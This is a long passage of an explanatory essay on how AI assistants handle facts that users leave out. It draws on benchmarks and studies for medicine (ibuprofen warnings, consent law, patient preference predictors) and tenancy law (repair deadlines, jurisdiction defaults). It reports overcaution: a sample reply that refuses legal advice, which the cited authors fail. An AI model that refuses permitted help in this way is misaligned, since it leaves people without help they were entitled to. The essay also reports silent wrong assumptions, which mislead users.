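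People rarely ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person gives another instructions for a task. When an instruction such as "that but on the other side" was ambiguous, the other person rarely asked about the wording and usually acted on a guess. Some of these ambiguities caused confusion later. Guessing is reasonable when a partner can watch the work and object at once, but someone who receives a finished research report can't object while it is being written.

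### Which gaps models fill correctly

Models often guess correctly what a request leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the instructions developers write for applications such as a travel adviser. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, wrote instructions that included only some of them, and checked whether models met the others. In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time.

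The models did best on format, at 70.7 percent. For example, they often began with a summary without being told to. They did much worse, at 22.9 percent, on requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Users are also less likely to notice when one of these is missing. A traveller can see that an itinerary has no summary, but may not find out that they needed a visa until they reach the airport.

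A model that guessed an unstated requirement correctly didn't always do so after an update. When developers moved to a newer version of the same model, compliance fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who had relied on that default would have had no warning of the change.

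Developers can't solve the problem by stating every requirement. When given one requirement at a time, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met it 98.7 percent of the time on average. When given 19 at once, GPT-4o met 85.0 percent of them and Llama 79.7 percent. Yang and colleagues got better results by using an automatic search to choose which requirements to include, and the search often left out those the model already met by default. Newer models may handle long instructions better, but developers still have to know that a requirement exists before they can state it.

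The same limit applies to an assistant, which can disclose only the defaults it notices. A model that never considers visas doesn't break OpenAI's rule against lying by omission, because it isn't deliberately withholding anything, but the traveller still isn't told about them. Telling models to state their important assumptions will therefore do little about the ones they don't notice.

A developer could add a separate step in which the model looks for missing information before it answers. Su and Cardie's results suggest that this would find more gaps but also raise many false alarms. If 10 requests in 100 contained a real gap, a model with GPT-4.1's rates of success and error would flag seven or eight of them, along with about 47 of the other 90. Roughly six out of seven flags would be false alarms. The assistant would then need to apply the tests for disclosure to decide which flags to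 mention to the user.

For research agents, *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* proposes another signal, the search words that come from neither the user nor the documents the agent has found. These words made up a larger share of the agents' searches when a question lacked details, presumably because the agents drew them from their training. If a user mentions only a drug and bleeding, and the agent starts searching for "coughing up blood", the software could detect the new words and have the agent check with the user before writing the report.

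## Medicine: the missing facts about the patient

Someone with a sore knee asks an assistant, "Is it safe for me to take ibuprofen?" The answer depends on the person's age, health and other medicines, none of which they have mentioned. According to *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, an advice page from Britain's National Health Service, most adults can use the drug, so "yes" would be right for most people. For some of the others, ibuprofen could cause a stomach bleed or harm an unborn baby.

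### Facts that change the answer

The table combines the NHS's advice with the FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, which sets out the American medicines regulator's warnings.

| Missing fact | Official advice | Would the user know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor or pharmacist advises it | Usually, but perhaps not in the first weeks |
| Age | From 60, ask a doctor first, because stomach bleeding is more likely | Yes |
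| Kidney function | Ibuprofen may be unsuitable for people with a kidney condition | Not always, since early kidney disease often causes no symptoms |
| Other medicines | Don't combine it with aspirin or naproxen, and ask first if you take a blood thinner, a steroid or a diuretic | They know what they take, but perhaps not what type of drug it is |
| Past stomach ulcer | Ibuprofen may be unsuitable, because bleeding is more likely | Usually |

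Unlike the FDA, the NHS doesn't list being over 60 as a reason for caution, but it advises against ibuprofen throughout pregnancy. On its label, the FDA tells pregnant women to ask a health professional first, especially in the last three months. A later FDA warning, reproduced in *Ibuprofen FDA Alerts*, covers pregnancy from about 20 weeks, because the drug can in rare cases seriously damage the baby's kidneys. An assistant that doesn't know the user's country can pass on the stricter advice, since at worst a healthy person over 60 in the UK briefly consults a pharmacist without needing to.

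A conditional answer is usually enough for a general question like this one. The assistant could write: "Most adults can take ibuprofen for a few days. Check with a pharmacist first if you're pregnant or trying to be, are breastfeeding, are 60 or over, have asthma, have had a stomach ulcer, have heart, liver or kidney problems, or take any other medicine. If you can take paracetamol, try that first." The user can read this in fifteen seconds and see whether any of the conditions applies to them. The NHS recommends trying paracetamol first because ibuprofen can cause more side effects.

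A conditional answer fails when the user can't tell which condition applies. Someone who takes a "water tablet" may not know that it is a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water. If a user mentions a tablet for their blood pressure, the assistant should ask for its name. If a user asks how much medicine to give "my daughter", who may be a child or an adult, the assistant should ask her age. The parent can easily give it, whereas an answer covering every possibility would need a long table because children's doses vary with age.

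Tablet strength is easier to handle. The NHS's daily limit is six tablets of 200 mg or three of 400 mg, which is 1,200 mg either way. If the assistant silently assumes the weaker tablets and the user has the stronger ones, "no more than six" allows twice the limit. Giving both figures solves the problem, because the user can check the strength on the packet.

If a user who is already taking ibuprofen mentions black, sticky stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach, the assistant should tell them to get medical help at once before asking about their age and kidneys.

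### Facts, technique and values

Huang and colleagues borrow the term *inference gap* from clinical medicine, where it means the difference between what a clinician knows when treating a patient and the evidence a decision about that patient requires. Clinicians close the gap by asking questions, examining the patient or ordering tests. A base rate can help them choose which question to ask first.

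Suppose overlooking a blood thinner or a pregnancy does 100 units of harm on average, while overlooking hay fever, also on the NHS's list, does 1. If 10 percent of 70-year-olds who ask about ibuprofen take a blood thinner, 15 percent have hay fever and none is pregnant, the expected harm from not asking is 10 units for the blood thinner and 0.15 for hay fever. The assistant should therefore ask about the blood thinner first, even though hay fever is more common. Among 30-year-old women, if 0.5 percent take a blood thinner and 4 percent are pregnant, the expected harm is 0.5 units for the blood thinner and 4 for pregnancy, so the assistant should ask about pregnancy first.

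These rates don't justify assuming that a 30-year-old woman takes no blood thinner. The assistant would be right 199 times in 200, and Bayes' rule might improve the odds further, but the remaining woman would get dangerous advice that a short "if you take a blood thinner" clause could have prevented. Rare mistakes also add up. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. If an unstated assumption overlooked a dangerous condition in one in a thousand of them, it would affect more than 230,000 people a week.

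The assistant can explain how to take the tablets without asking, because the standard advice doesn't depend on the user's preferences. The NHS advises taking them with or after food, leaving at least four hours between doses, using the smallest dose that works and stopping after ten days unless a doctor advises otherwise.

Whether the relief is worth the risk is a question of values. The answer is often obvious for a sore knee, but not for a cancer patient offered a treatment that may add three months of life, most of them spent in hospital. A doctor can estimate how much time the treatment may add, but only the patient can decide whether that time is worth having on those terms, even if most other patients accept the treatment. This is the division between means and ends again, and a doctor can mistake a judgement about values for one about technique.

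### What a doctor has to disclose

Courts once judged what a doctor should tell a patient largely by what other doctors told theirs. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected that standard. A surgeon had operated on 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury's back without mentioning an about one percent risk of paralysis, and Canterbury was left partly paralysed. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding on treatment. Some American states still use the older standard.

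Britain's Supreme Court reached a similar view in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (Kerr and Reed, 2015). Nadine Montgomery was a little over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies larger. In a vaginal birth, she faced a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because she thought that serious injury to the baby was very unlikely and that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she considered against their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, which cut off or restricted the baby's oxygen supply for 12 minutes, and he developed cerebral palsy.

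The Scottish courts rejected the claim because a responsible body of doctors would also have said nothing. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be "likely to attach significance to" it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

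The court took the second part of the test from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*. Maree Whitaker was almost blind in one eye and had repeatedly asked about possible complications before surgery on it. Her surgeon didn't mention a risk of roughly 1 in 14,000 to her good eye, and she lost the sight in it. Many patients might ignore a risk that small, but the surgeon had good reason to know she wouldn't.

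Kerr and Reed distinguish two roles that the obstetrician had confused. A doctor needs medical skill to work out a treatment's risks, but not to decide whether the patient should hear about them, because the patient is entitled to choose which risks to run and may do so for reasons that aren't medical. Lady Hale, who agreed with them, thought the obstetrician's view of caesareans did not look like "a purely medical judgment". The profession still sets the standard for technique. Medical Protection's *New judgment on patient consent* explains that the older test, whether a responsible body of doctors would support what was done, still applies to other kinds of alleged negligence.

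The obstetrician in this case also relied on an unstated default that turned out to be wrong. She would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kg. She estimated 3.9 kg, but that was for a birth at 38 weeks, and she had arranged to induce labour at 38 weeks and five days. She also ignored the scan's 10 percent margin of error, which put the upper end of her estimate at about 4.3 kg. The baby weighed 4.25 kg. If she had told her patient, "This assumes you give birth at 38 weeks and the scan is exact", either of them might have questioned it.

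Mrs Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The trial judge held that this created no duty to explain the risks, because she hadn't asked about specific ones. The Supreme Court's test doesn't require patients to know what to ask, and that matters just as much when the adviser is an AI assistant. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of how people seek health information from chatbots, notes that patients often omit details from a first message because they don't know which ones are important. One patient asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and nothing could be done about it.

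These judgments bind doctors, not software, but they help show what an assistant should state. Kerr and Reed say that a risk's materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on what the risk would do to the patient's life, how much the benefit matters to them and what the alternatives are. These factors all go into L, the loss from a wrong guess, in the earlier formula for choosing between silence and a stated assumption. An assistant may know the chance of a stomach bleed quite well and still have little idea how bad one would be for a user who lives alone, two hours from a hospital.

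The court also warned doctors against "bombarding the patient with technical information", so pasting in the whole leaflet wouldn't be enough. Patients may decline to hear about risks. A user who writes "just tell me yes or no" can waive an explanation of how ibuprofen irritates the stomach, but the assistant still doesn't know whether they take a blood thinner, so it has to ask or make its short answer conditional on that.

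### Patients who cannot answer

An unconscious patient can't choose between treatments, and most people leave no written instructions. Relatives or friends, known as surrogates, then decide. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for their decision. Under *substituted judgment*, they choose what the patient would have chosen. Under *best interests*, they choose the option that would do most for the patient's wellbeing.

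Surrogates find substituted judgment difficult. To measure their accuracy, researchers usually describe hypothetical situations to patients, such as a long coma after a stroke, and ask which treatments they would want. Surrogates separately predict the patients' answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* discusses a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. In the studies of percentage agreement collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median was 71 percent, with a range of 33 to 100 percent. In one of these studies, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences with them were considerably more accurate.

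Agreement of 71 percent is less impressive when compared with a simple guess. In the advance-directive experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, someone who knew nothing about the participants could have predicted "comfort" as everyone's overall goal of care and been right about 80 percent of the time. Those participants were answering a different question, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a statistical guess might be about as accurate as a relative's.

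Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a method of this kind in 2014, the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. It could use age, gender, religion, education and other characteristics that correlate with treatment preferences. Rid and Wendler think it could predict an average person's wishes at least as accurately as surrogates do.

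The main objection, set out in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, is that respecting autonomy means basing a decision about a patient's body on that patient's own values, not on correlations with race, age or income. Two 80-year-old widows with the same religion and schooling would get the same prediction, even if one had told her friends for years that she never wanted to be on a ventilator. There is also the reference class problem, since comparing the patient with a different group could change the answer about whether to keep them alive.

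Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in response, which they call the P4. It is a language model trained further on the patient's own digital record, such as their social media posts. The evidence would then come from the patient, but it might have little to do with the decision. Someone can write ten thousand messages about football and their grandchildren without mentioning ventilators, and the model will still produce a fluent prediction. If one message clearly addresses ventilators, a relative could read it without the model. The model would be most useful between these two cases, when many small remarks add up to an attitude the patient never stated outright.

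*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the personalised approach partly on the grounds that surrogates are often wrong and many find the responsibility very stressful. It also argues that in many cases no treatment is clearly best on medical grounds, so somebody has to estimate how the patient would weigh the outcomes. These are good reasons to build and test predictors, but they aren't evidence that predictors work. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of the research, reports that predictors were not yet in use for real treatment decisions. A fair trial would compare the predictor, surrogates and a simple majority guess on the same patients.

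*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using a computer model to predict a patient's wishes. The other five said a prediction wouldn't have helped them because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many of the surrogates wanted the surrogate to keep the final say, and some feared that hospitals would use predictors to refuse expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

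The autonomy objection is much weaker if the patient agreed to a predictor beforehand, since they would then have chosen how others should guess, but it still holds if nobody asked them. Most of an AI assistant's users can state their own values, so the assistant doesn't need to predict them. If a daughter asks what treatment her mother with dementia should have, the assistant can ask what her mother used to say about illness, or how she reacted when a friend was dying. The answers would help the daughter more than the average view of women in their eighties would.

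### How well models notice what is missing

The best-known test of health conversations is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language model wrote most of the conversations, physicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each one, and another model does the marking. One of HealthBench's seven themes is *context-seeking*, which, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), tests whether a model can detect that important clinical details are missing and ask for them.

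OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores out of 100, as corrected on September 22, 2026:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (critical behaviours that several physicians agreed on) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

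OpenAI believes the original test is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, beyond which differences in score mean little, and recommends the Professional version instead. The system card has no separate score for context-seeking, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from asking better questions.

The scoring may also affect how models handle missing facts. OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 extra characters. The conditions in the ibuprofen answer above take up about 200 characters, which lowers the score by 1.2 points, nearly the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A conditional answer therefore has to meet more of the physicians' criteria to make up for its length, while a short question loses almost no points.

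OpenAI also had physicians compare its models' replies with replies written by other physicians, using 3,500 reviewed responses. Both the physicians and older models failed to seek necessary context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant did. The physicians who wrote replies had unlimited time and internet access, but they might have asked more questions in a consultation, where patients can answer within seconds.

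Search summaries seem to do worse. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) put HealthBench questions to Google and scored the AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. On 495 context-seeking questions, the summaries earned 35.2 percent of the available points, compared with 62.0 percent on emergency referrals. The points were for accuracy and completeness, so the score measures how well a summary answered an incomplete question, not how often it asked for more information.

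*PSEBench* (2026) directly measured whether models ask for missing facts. The models had to assess reports of patient safety incidents, including 1,362 cases in which a necessary fact was missing but available on request. Claude models, the leading Gemini models and the GPT-5.5 family asked about one question per case on average, which is roughly what the task required. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-nano and several others often didn't ask. Three models specialised for medicine almost never did, so medical knowledge evidently doesn't make a model check for missing facts. Llama-3.1-8B asked four or more questions in most cases but seldom found the missing fact.

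Counting the questions a model asks is therefore not enough. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) would have examiners decide beforehand which questions are essential and which are merely useful. A model that misses an essential question would score lower than one that asks every essential question in a poor order. If a patient asks about taking ibuprofen for knee pain, "Do you take any other medicines?" is essential, and "How long has your knee hurt?" is useful.

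In August 2026, Huang and colleagues published a test of what models ask and when they stop, using 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the logic problems, models classed only 0.6 percent of incomplete problems as complete, but they were much worse at judging how much was missing. When two facts were needed, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model picked exactly the right facts more than 40 percent of the time. A poor first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, the chance of eventually getting enough information was then within five percentage points of the chance after a good first question.

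For the medical problems, the researchers took diagnostic decision trees from guidelines and textbooks and hid the last few findings on the path to a diagnosis or treatment. The model asked for findings one at a time, and a second model supplied them. The order of the questions mattered. With pelvic pain, for example, the right examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order gave fewer correct final answers, even when they ended up with every fact they needed. Giving them the decision trees word for word greatly reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. The tests count every question the same, though asking a patient's age takes a second and testing kidney function requires a blood sample.

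Huang and colleagues warn that models may silently assign "presumptive values" to missing facts, though they did not measure how often this happens. For example, a model that assumes the patient is a 40-year-old man will leave out the warnings about pregnancy and for people over 60. Experiments by Neplenbroek and colleagues give some reason for concern, since small models inferred a user's gender and race from the topics the user discussed. But an assistant rarely needs to guess either. Neither authority's advice on who should avoid ibuprofen mentions race, and the only warnings that depend on sex concern pregnancy and breastfeeding. The assistant can mention both without guessing the user's sex.

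Developers can't fix the problem just by telling models to ask more questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites earlier work in which an instruction to ask clarifying questions made models perform worse. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) tested a broader instruction, which told models to ask focused questions when needed, give guidance with "explicit assumptions where possible" and not invent facts about the patient. All four models tested scored higher on HealthBench Professional with it, before and after the adjustment for length. The two results come from different models and tests, but the second instruction may have worked better because it let the models help while they asked. With ibuprofen, that would mean giving the short conditional answer and ending with "Do you take any other medicines?"

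## Law: the missing jurisdiction

A tenant who hasn't said where they live writes, "My heating has stopped working. How long does my landlord have to fix it?" With ibuprofen, an assistant that didn't know the user's country could pass on the stricter of two official warnings and do little harm. In housing law, no cautious answer works everywhere, because each place sets its own time limits and rules about what the tenant must do first.

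### One broken boiler, four rules

Under Washington State's *RCW 59.18.070*, a landlord whose tenant has no heat must start work within 24 hours of receiving written notice of the fault, unless circumstances beyond the landlord's control prevent it.

In England, the answer depends on who owns the home. *Awaab's Law in the social rented sector*, a collection of government documents, sets out the duties of social landlords, mainly councils and housing associations. In an emergency, the landlord must investigate and make the home safe within 24 hours of becoming aware of the fault. For a serious but less urgent fault, the landlord has ten working days to investigate and five more to make the home safe. *Safer social homes with stronger Awaab's Law protections* (2026), an explainer from the housing ministry (MHCLG), lists heating failure among the hazards covered. The ministry gives the total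 for less urgent faults as 15 days or less, but these are working days, so a tenant could wait three weeks.

Private tenants in England don't yet have these time limits. In October, the housing ministry (MHCLG) began asking for views on extending the limits to them, in *Extending Awaab's Law to private rented tenancies and to licences* (2026). For now, a private landlord generally has a "reasonable time" to repair the heating after learning of the fault.

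| Where the tenant lives | What the landlord must do | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State | Start work within 24 hours | Written notice |
| England, social housing, emergency | Make the home safe within 24 hours | The landlord becomes aware |
| England, social housing, serious but less urgent | Investigate within 10 working days, then make the home safe within 5 more | The landlord becomes aware |
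| England, private landlord | Repair within a reasonable time | The landlord learns of the fault |

An assistant could tell both a tenant in Seattle and a council tenant in Leeds "24 hours" and still mislead the tenant in Seattle. A phone call is enough to start the 24 hours for the tenant in Leeds, but not for the one in Seattle.

The applicable law also depends on the date. The English rule for less urgent cases of cold took effect on 30 November 2026, the day MHCLG published *Social tenants get stronger protections from unsafe homes* (2026). A model that relied on its training would probably miss the rule.

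### Four replies to the tenant

A silent default might be "Your landlord has 24 hours to start repairs once you've told them in writing." Adding "In Washington State" turns it into a stated assumption, and a tenant in Leeds will see at once that the rule isn't theirs. The addition is only three words, so an assistant gains almost nothing by leaving it out.

But a stated guess will usually be wrong. Most American housing law is state law, and only about one American in nine lives in California, the most populous state. An assistant that always assumed California would therefore be wrong for most users, even if they were all American. Those users would read a rule that didn't apply to them and then have to write back with their location, which takes at least as long as answering a question.

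A conditional answer can't cover fifty states and every other country. It works better once the assistant knows the country and only a few possibilities remain. For example, a tenant in England could get one sentence about social landlords and another about private ones.

Even a short conditional answer can be wrong if the model assigns a rule to the wrong jurisdiction. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

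When a question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 answered correctly 99.6 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 98.3 percent. When the models had to match three jurisdictions to their conclusions, GPT-5.6 got all three right 43.7 percent of the time and Claude 86.9 percent. The format may explain part of the drop, because GPT-5.6 scored 98.1 percent when choosing the correct set of three from ready-made options. Still, a tenant who received two rules with the places swapped could not easily detect the error.

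The best reply about the broken heating asks a question and gives some immediate help: "Report it in writing today, keep a copy, and mention any baby or older person in the home. Where do you live, and is your landlord private, a council or a housing association?" The advice is sensible in all four situations, and in Washington the written report also starts the landlord's deadline to act. Nearly every tenant can answer the question.

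### Correct law for someone else

If an assistant applies the wrong place's law, a user who checks the answer will find a real statute containing the number the assistant gave, and may become more confident in an answer that doesn't apply to them. An invented court case is easier to catch because a user who searches for it will find nothing.

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) argues that researchers should judge legal answers by *legal warrant*. A legal claim has warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies in the relevant jurisdiction, is current and has the legal force that the answer gives it. In the paper's example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The limit is 30 days in ordinary federal civil cases, but 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An assistant that answered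 "yes" could cite a genuine rule and still give this user the wrong deadline.

If the assistant gives too short a deadline, the user may rush, or give up on day 40 with 20 days left. If it gives too long a deadline, the user may lose the right to bring the claim, and may learn this only when the court rejects their papers, too late for a correction to help. In the earlier formula, the harm from a late correction is therefore almost as great as the loss itself, as with the non-refundable deposit.

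One of their test questions is close to the tenant's. A landlord won't repair the heat, and the tenant asks, "How many days do I have to file a claim?" Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to it:

- The first gives a general limit of 30 days. It fails because no such limit applies everywhere.
- The second refuses to give legal advice. It states nothing false, but it fails because it withholds help that the assistant could safely give.
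- The third explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the court or tribunal. It offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks where the tenant lives and when they gave notice. This one passes.

The third answer would be better still if it explained the steps instead of offering to. Refusing is harmful because many people have nowhere else to get legal help. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. The study found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their civil legal problems.

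Their proposed scoring lets one reply combine several actions, such as answering part of a question, asking for a fact and warning about a risk. A reply that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets no credit for how it handled the gap. A reply that includes a useful question but also claims too much gets limited credit. This is stricter than OpenAI's general advice to attempt the task and state assumptions, but the two are compatible if the assistant attempts only the parts that don't depend on the missing jurisdiction. Because the researchers wrote all the answers, their results illustrate a standard and don't show how often models meet it.

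### Which country's law models assume

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Zhizhi Wang and Harini Suresh tested how models respond when a question names no country. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and prepared each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese.

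The researchers tested four models from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered every prompt under three conditions. In one, it had no system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. In another, the researchers told it to be helpful, direct and concise. In the third, they told it to "Give only one answer: state your single best response."

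This produced 2,520 answers. One bilingual annotator labelled each answer by the country whose system it described, without seeing which model had written it. A second person independently labelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83.3 percent.

Wang and Suresh report most of their results separately for the American and Chinese models. Combining the two groups gives these figures:

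| Instruction | Language of the prompt | US law | Chinese law | Another single jurisdiction | Several jurisdictions | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful, direct and concise | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Helpful, direct and concise | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
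| One answer only | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

The language of the prompt affected the models' choice of law more than the developer's location did. When the models could give only one answer, the Chinese models used US law for 81.1 percent of English prompts, compared with 69.6 percent for the American models. In every condition, all seven models used Chinese law more often for Chinese prompts and US law more often for English ones.

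Instructing models to give one answer roughly tripled the share of English prompts answered under US law but hardly changed the share of Chinese prompts answered under Chinese law, though among the Chinese models that share fell from 61.7 percent without the instruction to 46.1 percent with it. Without the instruction, models often answered English prompts by comparing several countries. A developer who wants short, decisive answers may therefore remove the comparison that would have alerted a user in Canada that the law differs by country.

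These figures don't show how often models assume a country without saying so. The annotator gave the same label to an answer that began "In the United States" and one that discussed American tax brackets without naming the country. There was also no separate label for clarifying questions. A user can easily correct a stated assumption about their country, so the rate of harmful answers must be below 74.5 percent, but the study can't show how far below.

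Wang and Suresh list other limits. The prompts were brief by design and don't represent what people really ask. The study covered only two languages and didn't measure whether users noticed or acted on a wrong answer. It also can't isolate the effect of language, because translation changes the wording and companies may add hidden instructions. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so they narrowed down the likely country more than the English prompts did. A model that inferred the country from those characters would still be wrong about a Chinese speaker who rents a flat in Seattle.

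### Real questions, with and without web search

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models silently default to American information when answering real questions. Three models were given 3,077 English requests for information, mostly from logs of people's conversations with chatbots. An answer failed if the user had given no sign of their country and the model presented American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. An answer that clearly said its information was American passed. In one failure, a user asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the model listed American agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service.

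On average, 9.1 percent of answers failed without web search and 13.1 percent with it. Averaging over the two types of question in the study gives approximate rates for each model:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14% | 9% |

Searching in English may bring up many American pages, though that wouldn't explain why Gemini improved. The researchers tested only whether search reduced failures, which it did significantly only for Gemini. They didn't test whether the increases in failures for GPT-5.4 and Claude could be due to chance.

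The rates are also uncertain because people found this criterion hard to apply. Two of the researchers agreed only modestly on which answers failed, even after discussing their differences (a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A model then graded the full set, matching the human labels on 83 percent of a small sample. Only 8 percent of the questions were about law, and many of the rest, such as those about religion or nutrition, have answers that hardly depend on the country, so the failure rate for questions like the tenant's could be much higher than the average.

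### Cues to the user's location

An assistant can sometimes infer the jurisdiction without asking. Ceron and colleagues treated several cues as enough to establish an American context, including the name of a state, American forms such as the W-2, and programmes such as Medicare. But Australia's public health insurance is also called Medicare, so a programme's name may not identify the country.

| Cue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
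|---|---|---|
| A named city or state | The place itself | Some places share a name, such as Birmingham in England and in Alabama |
| A named agency or programme | Usually one country | A few names exist in more than one country |
| Device location | Where the user is now | The user may be travelling, or asking for someone else |
| Currency | £ suggests the UK | £ doesn't separate England from Scotland, and many countries use $ |
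| Spelling | "Colour" suggests the user isn't American | Britain, Canada, Australia and India all use it |
| Language | A group of countries | Migrants and students often write in their first language |

A cue's usefulness also depends on the legal question. For a broken boiler, the relevant place is where the home is, so a phone's location is good evidence if the tenant is writing from home. But it is misleading when a student in Seattle asks about their parents' flat in Beijing, and the language of the request may be a better guide. Income tax usually depends on where the person is resident, which a phone's location after one week abroad doesn't show.

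Several weak cues can together indicate the jurisdiction. A user in Leeds who mentions pounds and "the council" almost certainly rents in England. The assistant can then answer under English law, but it should still name England, since this adds only one word. If the only cue is spelling or language, the assistant should ask.

A model may get the law wrong even when the place is clear. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from late 2024 on the same 100 legal problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers found errors in 45 percent of the responses for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as a reference to the wrong subsection. Housing had the highest error rate, and every summary of the main tenancy statute for Sydney contained an error. Newer models do much better on *CROSSLEX* when a question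 names one jurisdiction, but those are multiple-choice questions about three large legal systems. If the tenant lives in a smaller place, an assistant should look up the official text before giving a time limit.

### Gaps in a contract

The tenant needs to know which law already applies, but someone who asks for a contract can often choose the law. Each gap the assistant fills may also change what the parties owe each other. Suppose a user writes, "Draft a contract for the sale of forty oak tables to a hotel." The request doesn't state the price, the governing law, or whether the user is the furniture maker or the hotel.

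If the parties sign a contract without a price, the law may supply one. Section 2-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, whose sales rules nearly every American state has adopted, sets a reasonable price at the time of delivery, but only if the parties meant to make a contract without settling the price. If they meant to be bound only once they had agreed on a price, there is no contract until they do. Britain's Sale of Goods Act 1979 also requires the buyer to pay a reasonable price when the contract doesn't determine one. Both rules are majoritarian defaults, meaning they supply the term most parties would have chosen.

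If a draft says "price to be agreed" and the parties never agree, the American code can again supply a reasonable price. In *May and Butcher v The King* (1929), Britain's House of Lords held that an agreement that left the parties to settle the price later was not a contract. English courts have since enforced some similar agreements, but an assistant can't treat the phrase as harmless until it knows which country's law applies.

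If the contract names no governing law, a court will choose one under its own rules. In the European Union, this is usually the law of the seller's country. A United Nations convention on international sales also applies automatically to many contracts between businesses in different member countries. The United States, Germany and China have joined it, but the United Kingdom hasn't. The convention could therefore govern a sale by a furniture maker in Munich to a hotel in Chicago, even if neither business has read it.

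These rules protect people who have already signed, but they are a poor reason to leave a term out of a new draft. The parties could still end up in court over a reasonable price for an oak table. An assistant shouldn't invent the price either, because "$400 per table" looks finished and a hurried user might sign it. A visible blank, such as "[price per table]", is safer. For the governing law, the assistant should ask where both parties are based. A clause choosing New York law looks routine, and a furniture maker in Leeds might not think about it until a dispute arises.

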